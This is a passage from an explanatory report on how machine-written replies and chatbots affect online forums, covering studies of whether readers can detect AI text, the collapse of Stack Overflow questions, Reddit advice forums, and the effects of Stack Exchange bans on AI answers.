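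(0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) ÷ (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.55 ÷ 0.25 = 2.2

His confidence should rise only to 69 percent, or to 62.5 percent if he believes that machines write half the replies. The report helps him less, even though the person who wrote it told the truth.

These losses would shrink if readers could recognise machine-written replies. The woman could then ignore them and wait for somebody who has taken the drug to reply.

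### Whether readers can spot machine text

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, a study done before ChatGPT existed, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, and guessing would have scored 50. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each judgment whether they were right made almost no difference.

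Still, the participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, because they shared rules of thumb, most of them wrong. They took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, but such mentions didn't indicate one. They took grammar mistakes as a sign of a machine, although texts with mistakes were 15 percent less likely to be machine-written. When the researchers picked out AI texts that looked human by these rules, people judged 65.7 percent of them to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the texts that people had written.

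Newer tests have mostly had the same result. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one, Hungarian readers identified the author of short narratives 66 percent of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a person or an AI. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who didn't know. In the studies most similar to forum replies, consumers judging restaurant reviews were right 53.2 percent of the time, and 45 mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from an expert's.

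Ramos's review probably understates how well a few people can spot AI writing. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, so results from a very small study could hardly ever count as better than chance. That is why the exceptions don't include two admissions raters who spotted AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the clues. Having a human text for comparison also helps. People in *Too Good to Be Real?* had one, and they nearly always found the AI answer less human-looking. Someone reading a forum has only one reply to judge and no answer known to be human to compare it with.

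In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) report the test closest to a real forum. They took questions and doctors' answers from r/AskDocs and had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions, deleting disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor". Each of 252 people in Britain read three questions about either diabetes or back pain, with one reply to each, and judged who had written it. About half had the condition they read about or lived with somebody who did. About half of all participants received a short training with marked-up examples of machine text.

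Only the topic affected how well people could tell who had written an answer. Experience of the condition and training didn't help. People who read about back pain got 2.02 out of 3 right on average, while people who read about diabetes got 1.42, slightly worse than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Their comments may explain the difference, since 29 participants commented on the emotion in the chatbot's diabetes advice and only one did so for back pain. Many took warmth as evidence of a human author, but a chatbot can write warmly on request. GPT-3.5 is an old model and current ones write more fluently, though readers have also had several years to learn what machine text looks like.

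AI-assisted text is at least as hard to recognise. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people four posts each, one as its author wrote it and three reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the smaller model Gemma 3. Participants were right 49 percent of the time. When unsure, they assumed a human author, which lowered their score because most of the posts were reworked.

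Moderators, who see far more posts than most members, have the same trouble. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, one moderator said that he and his fellow moderators couldn't promise that the content they moderated came from people. So the woman with the drug can't count on picking out the human replies unless she is one of the few readers who are good at it.

### What suspicion does to trust

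Readers who can't tell who wrote a text will often suspect the wrong people. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which participants reviewed profiles of invented freelance writers, each with a sample press release. Participants who suspected a writer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less inclined to hire the writer. Kadoma and colleagues call this damage a perceptual harm because it can affect people whether or not they used AI. However, the participants formed these suspicions themselves, so some may have disliked the writing first and suspected AI afterwards.

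A 2019 experiment on Airbnb profiles by Maurice Jakesch and others avoids this problem. As Joos and colleagues recount, hosts had written all the profiles themselves, but participants trusted a host less when a label attributed the profile to an AI writing assistant. The suspicion came from the label, so the quality of the writing can't have caused it. People can also become suspicious without a label. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts were often suspicious when they weren't told whether AI was involved, even if people had written every word. Readers who were told that AI had helped trusted the abstract more.

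Readers also raise this suspicion without a researcher asking about it. Dibia studied 863 Amazon reviews that gave 78 bestselling books three stars or fewer. In about 4.4 percent of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1 percent (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, but the suspicion appeared in every category, including gardening (5.7 percent). Some reviewers gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic, which human writing can just as easily be. Dibia sampled only critical reviews that other customers had voted helpful, so the study can't show how many ordinary readers have such suspicions.

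In the experiment with LinkedIn posts, however, participants trusted the reworked posts as much as the originals, and some instructions to the model raised trust. The instruction that raised it most also told the model to add an idea the author had never had. But nobody had mentioned AI to the participants before they gave these ratings. Readers seem to lose trust once something prompts them to doubt who wrote a text, and forum users today come across bans on AI answers, arguments over who used a chatbot and news stories about bots.

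### What users say

Few researchers have asked forum users about this directly. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* surveyed 217 users of sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu, and interviewed 11. Respondents reported asking fewer questions after generative AI appeared than before, with the average rating falling from 3.78 to 3.18. The survey can't separate the effects of doubt and convenience, and most interviewees tried AI first for quick facts, which is substitution rather than doubt.

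Two interviewees did link doubt to their choices. They couldn't tell human answers from machine ones and asked, "why might I not as well stick with AI for direct answers?" The woman in the example reasons the same way once she expects more than one in six answers to be machine-written. If the forum is going to give her a machine's answer, she can get one faster herself. But doubt doesn't push everyone towards chatbots. Another interviewee, who had never used AI, gave the same difficulty as a reason.

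According to the researchers, users who suspected automation either disengaged or asked for stricter moderation. One interviewee muted topics that AI spam had flooded, another moved to smaller specialist groups because "they still feel human", and a third clicked away whenever members fought over who had used AI. None of the interviewees they quote had left a site altogether, but a moderator who had shown interest in an interview withdrew, writing that he had decided to leave his community. The researchers don't say whether AI was his reason. About half the survey respondents said they ignored posts they suspected of being AI-generated. Because these suspicions are often wrong, people who write their own posts lose some readers too.

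The survey probably missed many of the people who gave up on the sites. The researchers recruited partly on Reddit and Zhihu, and some people they approached for interviews declined because they were no longer active.

The 15 people interviewed for *PeerPen* tried the writing assistant on a copy of Reddit, replying to real posts from mental health communities. Several worried about what would happen if everyone had such a tool. One expected replies to become monotonous. Another imagined someone who had posted for help wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Once people know that helpers have such a tool, they may doubt even the replies that helpers wrote without it, an effect the researchers call *authorship spillover*.

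The interviewees were making predictions about a tool that doesn't exist on Reddit, and they had just spent part of an hour watching software write sympathetic replies. Twelve of the 15 were under 25, and eight mostly read such forums without posting. Like the survey, the interviews record stated attitudes in a small sample, and people who say they would distrust a forum may keep using it.

### Cheap text in job applications

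Nobody has directly measured how much a careful forum reply used to reveal about its author, but economists have measured the equivalent for job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. According to Stafford, their data covered 2.7 million applications for 61,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

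Before language models were common, the system worked much as Spence described. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job successfully. Employers behaved as if they knew this. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Once the models were common, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

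Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These figures come from a model, though Stafford's post presents them as changes that took place.

AI doesn't always make expertise harder to judge from writing. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. On average, access to ChatGPT made employers and investors 4 to 9 percent less accurate in judging the writers' expertise, and more eager for costlier evidence such as background checks. But when the writers came from countries where English isn't the main language, judgments became more accurate, because ChatGPT improved the experts' pitches more than the novices'.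 The engineer in Warsaw may be a similar case. In his own broken English he might seem not to understand radiators, and a translation lets readers see that he does.

Two differences between forums and hiring suggest that doubt about authorship does less damage on forums. An employer reads a proposal to guess at work not yet done, but a forum answer is the work itself, so a programmer who can run the suggested code has little need to know how much effort went into it. Job applicants also have money at stake and send out many applications, while most forum members, apart from marketers and some people who collect points, gain little from faking.

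Askers also fare worse than the employers in the simulation, who as a group lost nothing because a 5 percent fall in wages made up for the weaker workers they hired. Nothing similar makes up for weaker answers, since writing a post and waiting for replies take as long as before. So the evidence from hiring applies best to questions like the one about morning sickness, where the asker can't test the reply and has to rely on its author.

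### Votes, content and habit

Forum members can judge a reply by its votes and its author's reputation as well as its text. Votes still work on questions with testable answers, because people who try a bad fix can vote it down. They help less on questions about experience, because voters are no better than the asker at spotting an invented patient. Voters on Reddit mostly didn't penalise comments that a detector had flagged as machine-written. High ratings can also hide suspicion. In Dibia's sample, the book with the most complaints of AI authorship had 4.1 stars, although half its critical reviews raised the issue. Votes also come too late to help someone deciding whether to post.

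Reputation is somewhat better evidence, because points that a member earned before November 2022 can't have come from pasting ChatGPT's answers, though later points may have. Galdin and Silbert estimated that on Freelancer.com, reputation and the other facts visible on a worker's profile explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Stack Overflow scores may be more informative, since they are based on answers that other members could check. But a new member with real experience of a drug starts with no reputation.

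Readers who haven't thought about AI may care about what an answer contains without considering the effort behind it, and the experiment with LinkedIn posts supports this. Once readers do think about AI, effort matters to many of them. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many participants took heavy AI use as a sign of laziness, and they judged writers more harshly as the stated share of AI text rose. In a support forum, effort is part of what the asker wants, since it shows that somebody cared enough to write.

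The doubt may fade as people get used to machine text, much as few people now mind that a writer used a spelling checker. The Airbnb experiment offers some support for this. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted them about as much as participants who believed that people had written them all, but trust in AI profiles fell when participants saw a mixture. So the doubt might disappear if everyone assumed that every reply was machine-written, but this wouldn't help the woman who feels sick every morning, because she would expect a reply worth 4, which she could get from a chatbot without posting.

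She would gain if her doubt faded because she had learned how few replies on her forum come from machines. On Reddit, where most estimates of the share are low, an accurate belief would put her estimate below one in six, and she would post. But experience alone may not teach her this, because she may never learn who wrote a plausible reply about nausea, whereas someone who buys a lemon finds out when it breaks down. She could learn it from detector software only if the software were reliable. Her decision depends on what share of forum replies she believes are machine-written, and none of these studies reports what people believe that share to be.

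## How much of the fall in questions comes from chatbots replacing forums

Some people will stop asking questions on a forum if they doubt that a person will answer. Stack Overflow now receives only a very small fraction of the questions it did before ChatGPT appeared. But people also stop asking because they find a chatbot quicker, and the site had already been shrinking for years before then.

### Counting the questions

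Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) lists the monthly totals as they stood on 24 October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the highest month) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT came out on the 30th) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
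| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Other publications give somewhat different totals, mostly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total shrinks as people delete posts. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) had 207,204 for March 2014, 35 more than the October count. Totals for recent months shrink faster. The July 2026 total fell from 1,442 to 1,175 in under three months, and an early count for December 2024, quoted in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, was 25,566. Comparing a recent month's early count with a current count of an older month therefore makes the fall look smaller than it is.

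Deletion can't explain every difference between the counts. PPC Land reported 3,314 questions for December 2025, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862, and the October count is higher than both. The reason isn't clear, but by every count, the site's questions in mid-2026 were more than 99 percent below the peak.

Monthly questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. According to PPC Land, annual totals peaked at 2.18 million in 2016 and fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, about 15 percent a year. The site received 969 questions in September 2026. It would have received about 58,000 if it had kept losing 15 percent a year after November 2022, or about 82,000 if it had lost 7 percent a year, its average since the monthly peak in 2014. On these rough projections, the older decline accounts for between a quarter and a half of the questions lost since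 November 2022, and something new accounts for the rest. A half is probably too high, because questions rose in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, which makes the later fall look steeper.

### Leaving without distrust

Forums may lose questions to chatbots even when people fully trust the forums' answers. Like the woman who wanted to know about grapefruit juice, a programmer may take an error message to the assistant in their code editor because it is quicker.

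Doubt about answers should reduce questions most where askers have to take a stranger's word, and less among programmers, who can run the suggested code. Substitution should reduce them most where chatbots answer well, which includes common programming questions. If substitution is the main cause, Stack Overflow should have lost more questions than the advice forums, with the largest losses on its most common topics.

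### The first six months after ChatGPT

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less opportunity or reason to switch to ChatGPT, in order to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Users of the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site SegmentFault had less opportunity because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. Users of Stack Exchange's two mathematics sites had less reason because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The paper gives each site its own straight-line trend, removes the weekly ups and downs that all five sites shared, and attributes the remaining drop on Stack Overflow to ChatGPT.

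Posts (questions and answers together) fell by an average of 16 percent relative to the other sites, and the gap grew to about 25 percent by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 12 percent, though the statistical evidence for that figure is weaker. Before any adjustment, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. At the earlier rate of decline, about 7,000 a year, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

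The losses were largest in widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, as we would expect if chatbots were replacing forums, because the model was trained on more text about those languages. If people were leaving because they doubted that humans had written the answers, there is no obvious reason why those with Python questions would leave faster than those with obscure ones. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics cards, may even have increased.

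The method could err in either direction. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which would make the estimate too low. But Ibrahim and Zaki object that the method also attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months, including the site's ban on ChatGPT answers.

Burtch, Lee and Chen reached a similar result in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024). They found fewer visits and fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, with the losses concentrated among newer users, and no decline in Reddit's communities for developers. They suggested that people go to Reddit partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot doesn't replace. They compared activity with the year before, and as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, that can't separate ChatGPT's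 effect from a trend that was already under way.

Ibrahim and Zaki list other estimates for Stack Overflow. Quinn and Gutt found an 18.2 percent fall among casual users. Xue and others found an average fall of 14 percent that grew to 27.9 percent, although in an earlier version of the study they had found a fall of only 2.6 percent. The estimated size of the early effect depends on the method.

These findings mostly cover the months after ChatGPT's release, when it was a separate website that made many programming errors. The site's yearly percentage drop in questions has since grown, from 41 percent in 2023 to 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025, according to PPC Land's annual totals. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said they used AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44 to 62 to 79 percent over the same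 years. Two trends moving together don't prove that one caused the other, but the later falls are far too large for the disagreement over method to matter much.

### Advice forums on Reddit

Reddit's advice forums did not see a comparable drop in posts. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 of them, including r/legaladvice, r/AskDocs and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby forums, where most posts are projects, photos and chat. From December 2022 to May 2023, posts in the advice forums rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby forums, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error allowed for a relative fall of at most 3.4 percent.

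They then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. For advice forums the average result was close to zero, as it should be. Six forums where people ask out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had already been declining by about 18 percent a year, so the 18 percent fall the method gave for them after ChatGPT is not clear evidence of substitution. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn found a fall of 8.3 percent in 17 Reddit advice communities, but it had no such check because it compared the communities only with themselves a year before.

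Machine-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones. Hiding a fall of 8.3 percent would have taken about 5 extra machine-written posts in every hundred. That is more than Ibrahim and Zaki's central estimates of 2 to 3.4, though for three of the four models they tested, the margin of error extended above 5. By 2024–25, posts in the advice forums were up 24 percent relative to hobby forums. This increase can't be attributed to chatbots, because by then Google had also signed its licensing deal with Reddit and begun showing AI summaries above search results.

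The comparison could miss some of the loss to chatbots because people can also ask a chatbot hobby questions, such as why an orchid has yellow leaves. If hobby forums lost questions at the same rate as advice forums, the comparison would show no difference. The earlier dates can't reveal this problem, but hobby forums contain few such questions, so it probably hides a small loss at most.

Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at 29 support forums, such as r/GriefSupport, where doubt about the replies should do the most harm. After ChatGPT's release, posting in these forums kept pace with the hobby forums. At the earlier dates it had gained 11 percent a year on average, but the results ranged from a fall of 17 percent to a rise of 27 percent, so the lack of a gain after ChatGPT could easily be ordinary variation. If growth did stop, it may be because people doubted the replies or preferred to confide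 in a chatbot.

So far, neither competition from chatbots nor doubt about replies has emptied Reddit's advice forums, although a chatbot can answer many questions about tax or tenancy. Reddit's low share of machine-written replies may be part of the reason. As another reason, Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict posting rules push people with borderline questions towards a chatbot.

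### Which questions remain

Easy questions disappeared from Stack Overflow fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade 54,600 questions about Python, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions made up 33 percent on average before the release and 6.7 percent at the end, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions became more complex, and rare topics gained share from popular ones. Basic questions lost share mainly within popular topics. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study by Gallea that also found the later questions more complex, and better documented.

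These figures are shares of a total that was falling steeply. If Python questions are typical of the site, applying the shares to the Data Explorer totals gives about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of about 86 percent. Basic questions would have fallen by more than 99 percent. Advanced questions declined perhaps because chatbots improved and perhaps because fewer experts remain to answer them.

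Chatbots replaced good questions as well as poor ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts in early 2023 received about as many upvotes and downvotes as earlier posts, which would be surprising if the site had lost mainly its worst posts.

The growing share of advanced questions doesn't prove that chatbots caused the change. If beginners were leaving because members treated them badly, the remaining questions would also be harder on average.

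### Causes older than ChatGPT

Beginners had other reasons to leave. Stack Overflow's members try to keep one good copy of each question, so they close duplicates, sometimes within minutes and with a link to an old thread that doesn't fit. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a company vice-president, admitted that too many people found the site "a hostile or elitist place". A former contributor counted every month's questions for a blog post, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, and dates the start of the sustained decline to March 2018.

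From about 2020, developers also joined programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed, and turned to video, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* The same newsletter's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) reports that the decline in questions sped up in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

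The site's volunteer moderators were also in conflict with the company. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the strike that Stack Exchange moderators began in June 2023, using 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and 14 interviews. The company had privately asked moderators to stop flagging AI-generated posts, then published a policy that didn't match what it had told them. The strikers' complaints went back years, to decisions the company had made without consulting them, including its removal of a moderator in 2019. The study didn't measure the strike's effect on questions, but the strike can't explain the early fall, because del Rio-Chanona's data end in early June 2023, just as the strike began.

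None of these older causes changed suddenly at the end of 2022, so they can't explain why the decline steepened then. They may help explain why chatbots drew questions away from Stack Overflow but not r/techsupport. Suppose a beginner wants help with a loop. A good answer is worth 8 to him, and posting where strangers may scold him takes away 5. (The numbers are invented.) He gains 3, which beats getting no help, so he posts. Once a chatbot offers a free answer worth 4, he uses that instead. On a friendlier forum, where posting takes away only 2, he would gain 6 and still post.

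Neither the unfriendliness nor the chatbot alone would have taken his question off the forum. Because it took both, nobody can say what percentage of such losses is due to each. Chatbots have since improved, and once the free answer is worth 7, he leaves even a friendly forum. Unfriendliness probably had a large influence on who left Stack Overflow first, but it matters less to programmers now that a chatbot can answer most of their questions well.

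### The company's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to headlines about the site's decline in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In the company's 2026 survey, 64 percent of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and visiting to check answers from AI. The executive added that the site's answers now reach people through AI tools trained on them, and that the public site is only part of the company's business.

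Advanced questions now make up a larger share of all questions, but their number has fallen. The site received 969 questions in total in September 2026. Even if all of them had been advanced, that would be about 6 percent of the estimated 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022. Developers may be right that more of their own questions are advanced, but the site gets far fewer advanced questions because so many people have stopped asking.

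The 64 percent figure is harder to test because it is about visits. Most visitors have always read without asking, and people can keep reading a site's old questions while it loses new ones. The figure probably understates the change, though, because Stack Overflow (2026) collected the 30,903 survey responses, and people who have given up on a site are less likely to answer its survey.

The company's earlier forecast has been less accurate. In a 2023 post about its traffic, Stack Overflow expected beginners to ask fewer questions but AI tools to bring a surge of new problems and questions. New topics did appear. Han and colleagues found that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew almost nineteenfold as a share of questions, but only to 0.15 percent, and annual questions fell from about 789,000 in 2023 to 109,000 in 2025.

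### What later readers lose

A programmer who hits an error can find the answer in a forum thread from two years earlier, along with a comment warning that the fix stopped working in version 3. As KIberblick points out, a solution found in a private chat stays in one person's history. The company that runs the chatbot may learn from it, but other programmers can't.

People who ask a chatbot instead of a forum have little reason to consider the later readers who would have used the thread. Suppose a thread is worth 3 to the woman who starts it and 0.2 to each of 50 later readers, and a chatbot's answer is worth 4 to her. If she asks the chatbot instead, she gains 1 and the later readers together lose 10. Economists call this effect on others an externality.

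*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model in which a good decision takes both general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A programmer, for example, needs to know how databases lock their tables and what her own program is doing. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more useful. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own case and, as a by-product, add a little to the shared knowledge. They don't count that addition as a benefit because it mostly helps others.

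An AI assistant then offers advice fitted to each person's case. People make less effort, and each is better off at first. But the shared stock of general knowledge grows less, which makes effort less rewarding for those who come later, and they cut back further. If effort responds strongly enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice is still good. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*. In their model, making AI advice more accurate beyond some level can therefore leave people worse off, and they consider deliberately making the advice less precise to keep people learning.

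Stack Overflow replies that chatbots spread the same knowledge more widely, and part of the model supports this. In the model, pooling human knowledge better always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely. A beginner who would never have found the right thread can get its contents from a chatbot. If the chatbot can also give the 50 later readers an answer worth at least 0.2 to each of them, they lose nothing when nobody starts the thread. It almost certainly can for a common Python error, and such questions have left forums fastest. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that collapse was still possible when the same AI both pooled general knowledge and gave personal advice.

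The disagreement is therefore about problems nobody has yet written about, such as a bug in software released last month. The basic model assumes that shared knowledge starts with human effort, but AI coding agents can now supply some of it by reading source code and testing fixes. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate its own data, some general knowledge survived the collapse, but the danger remained unless that data was a perfect substitute for human effort. An agent's fix also stays private unless somebody publishes it. Stack Overflow has launched a test version of an exchange where agents can share and verify solutions, which might preserve some of this knowledge.

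An AI agent can't run code to find out what it is like to take a new drug for three months. The public record of that experience grows only when people who have taken the drug describe it, often because somebody asked. According to Ibrahim and Zaki's figures, people on Reddit were still asking questions.

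## Whether people asked more when sites banned machine-written answers

If doubt about who writes the answers keeps people from asking questions, they should ask more once a site promises to remove machine-written answers. In the winter after ChatGPT's release, some Stack Exchange communities made that promise and most did not, so researchers could compare the two groups. Their studies are the most direct evidence on whether machine-written answers make people less willing to ask, but their results conflict.

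### The bans and the reasons for them

Stack Overflow's moderators acted first, banning ChatGPT's answers in December 2022. They complained about errors, the flood of posts, and the many people posting answers "without the expertise or willingness to verify" them, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. They said they would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the posts would otherwise have been acceptable.

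By 10 December the moderators of a site for questions about English had also banned AI text, for three reasons (English Language & Usage Stack Exchange, 2022). First, members who post it pass off as their own something they did not write. Second, it reads well but is often wrong, and readers trust it because they expect someone fluent in English to know about English. Third, members who collect points for it may know nothing about the subject. Only the second reason concerns whether the answer helps the person who asked.

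Some members objected. One argued that the site already had a rule against nonsense and that the real problem was the people who upvoted it. Another defended a deleted answer to a question about the opposite of the Latin abbreviation *et seq.* Its author had credited ChatGPT with one suggestion, added two others, and concluded that anyone who used such a phrase would look silly. The member asked why voters couldn't judge this answer as they do when someone copies a dictionary entry. A commenter replied that anyone who knows enough to check an AI's text can write the answer without it. But the engineer in Warsaw knows enough about radiators to check a chatbot's English explanation, and he couldn't write it himself.

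On Server Fault, a site for people who run computer servers, a moderator announced a ban on ChatGPT answers before discussing it with the members or the other moderators. In *ChatGPT answers not permitted*, the moderator listed two signs of chatbot use: several long answers on unrelated subjects within a short time, and a positive result from a detector.

### Comparing communities with and without a ban

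Eighteen Stack Exchange communities had banned machine-written answers by April 2023. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares them with communities that had no ban, over the period from ChatGPT's release to 8 April 2023.

Communities that banned machine-written answers may differ from the rest in other ways, so Ma and colleagues matched the two groups on eight features measured in the five weeks before the first ban. These included a community's age, daily questions, answers per question, number of deleted answers and whether its subject was technical. The matched sample had 15 of the 18 banning communities and 85 others. It can't have included Stack Overflow, which was then receiving about 25,000 questions a week, because the busiest community in the sample received about 525.

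Ma and colleagues use a difference-in-differences comparison, so the gains they report are relative to similar communities without a ban. In an invented example, a community receives 20 questions a week before its ban and 19 after it, while similar communities without a ban go from 20 to 17. The estimated effect of the ban is two extra questions a week, a gain of about 12 percent, even though the community received fewer questions than before. A reported gain may therefore mean that people asked more, or that fewer of them left for ChatGPT.

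For each week, the researchers measured the number of questions in each community, the number of answers per question, and the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours. They chose eight hours because more than 70 percent of accepted answers arrive by then.

### More questions, fewer quick solutions

After a ban, communities received about 13 percent more questions than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 4 to 25 percent. The number of answers per question did not change, but the share of questions with a quickly accepted answer fell by 3.3 percentage points.

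After a ban, about 130 of every 1,000 questions had an accepted answer within eight hours, while about 163 would have had one without the ban. This drop of 3.3 percentage points reduced an asker's chance of a quick solution by a fifth.

Nearly all of this happened in non-technical communities, meaning those about the arts, daily life, culture and professions. Ma and colleagues also split the communities in two other ways, by how reliable ChatGPT was on the subject and by how much the questions were about people. Converted to percentages, their estimates are:

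| Communities | Change in questions | Change in share with a quickly accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | +14% | −3.3 points |
| Technical | +6% (may be zero) | −0.7 points (may be zero) |
| Non-technical | +25% | −6.7 points |
| ChatGPT more reliable | +6% (may be zero) | −5.1 points |
| ChatGPT less reliable | +25% | −0.5 points (may be zero) |
| Questions more about people | +12% | −1.6 points (may be zero) |
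| Questions less about people | +15% (may be zero) | −6.9 points |

(Ma and colleagues measured questions in logarithms. Their estimate for all communities, 0.130, works out at 13.9 percent, which they give as 13. The estimate for non-technical ones is 0.224, or 25 percent.)

The gain was modest in absolute terms because these communities are small. The typical non-technical community received about 9 questions a week, so a 25 percent rise brought that to about 11.

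The extra questions don't fully explain the loss of quick solutions. Without a ban, about 19.5 of every 100 questions in non-technical communities would have had a quickly accepted answer. If a ban brought 25 more questions and none of them was solved quickly, the share would have dropped to 15.6 percent (19.5 ÷ 125). It dropped to about 12.8 percent, so people were also slower to solve the kind of question they used to solve quickly, or askers were slower to accept an answer.

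Ma and colleagues found that after a ban, both questions and answers in non-technical communities became longer, more subjective and more concerned with other people. Such questions take longer to answer, which probably accounts for part of the delay.

The overall figure of 13 percent is less secure than the non-technical one. Communities announced their bans at different times, and the standard calculation partly compares those that ban later with those that have already banned, which distorts the result if a ban's effect changes over time. When Ma and colleagues used a newer method that avoids this problem, the rise across all communities shrank to 7 percent and could have been zero. The rise in non-technical communities was still 18 percent, but with a margin of error from 1 to 39 percent. The fall in quickly accepted answers in non-technical communities grew to 11.4 points.

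The evidence is also limited because some communities banned machine-written answers within days or weeks of ChatGPT's release. This left little time to observe them before the ban, and that time included Christmas. Ma and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the banning communities with at least a month of earlier data. They also tested a fake ban date and found no effect, as expected.

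### Where the extra questions came from

Ma and colleagues argue that where people asked more depended on how reliable ChatGPT was on a subject and how much askers wanted contact with people. Their evidence for the role of reliability is much better.

To measure ChatGPT's reliability, the researchers asked it up to ten older questions from each community, 1,612 in all. Two annotators with graduate-level education scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the answer the asker accepted, and the average was 3.375. Communities where ChatGPT scored below the median gained questions after a ban, while those where it scored above the median showed no clear gain. The gap between the two groups was far larger than chance would produce.

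Ten questions are too few to reveal much about any one community, and the annotators judged subjects from theology to cookery with the help of a search engine. Treating the accepted answer as correct adds more error, because askers often accept an answer that isn't the best one. Errors like these usually make a difference between groups look smaller, so the real difference may be larger.

To measure human contact, Ma and colleagues used a published list that rates English words by how social their meaning is, and averaged the ratings for each community's questions. Communities with more social questions gained 12 percent, a clear rise. The others gained 15 percent, but with so much variation that the true figure could be zero. Ma and colleagues interpreted this as a gain for the social communities only. But the second estimate is larger, and their own test found no clear difference between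 the groups (p = 0.402, meaning chance alone would often produce a gap that large). So the data don't show that wanting to talk to people made the difference.

Quick solutions followed the opposite pattern, becoming less common after the ban in communities where ChatGPT was reliable. This suggests that members there had been using it to write answers that askers accepted. On those subjects the ban removed useful answers, and people didn't ask more questions.

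### Cleaner answers or a promise of people

A ban removes machine-written answers, and it also tells everyone that the community wants people to write them. Askers could be responding to either.

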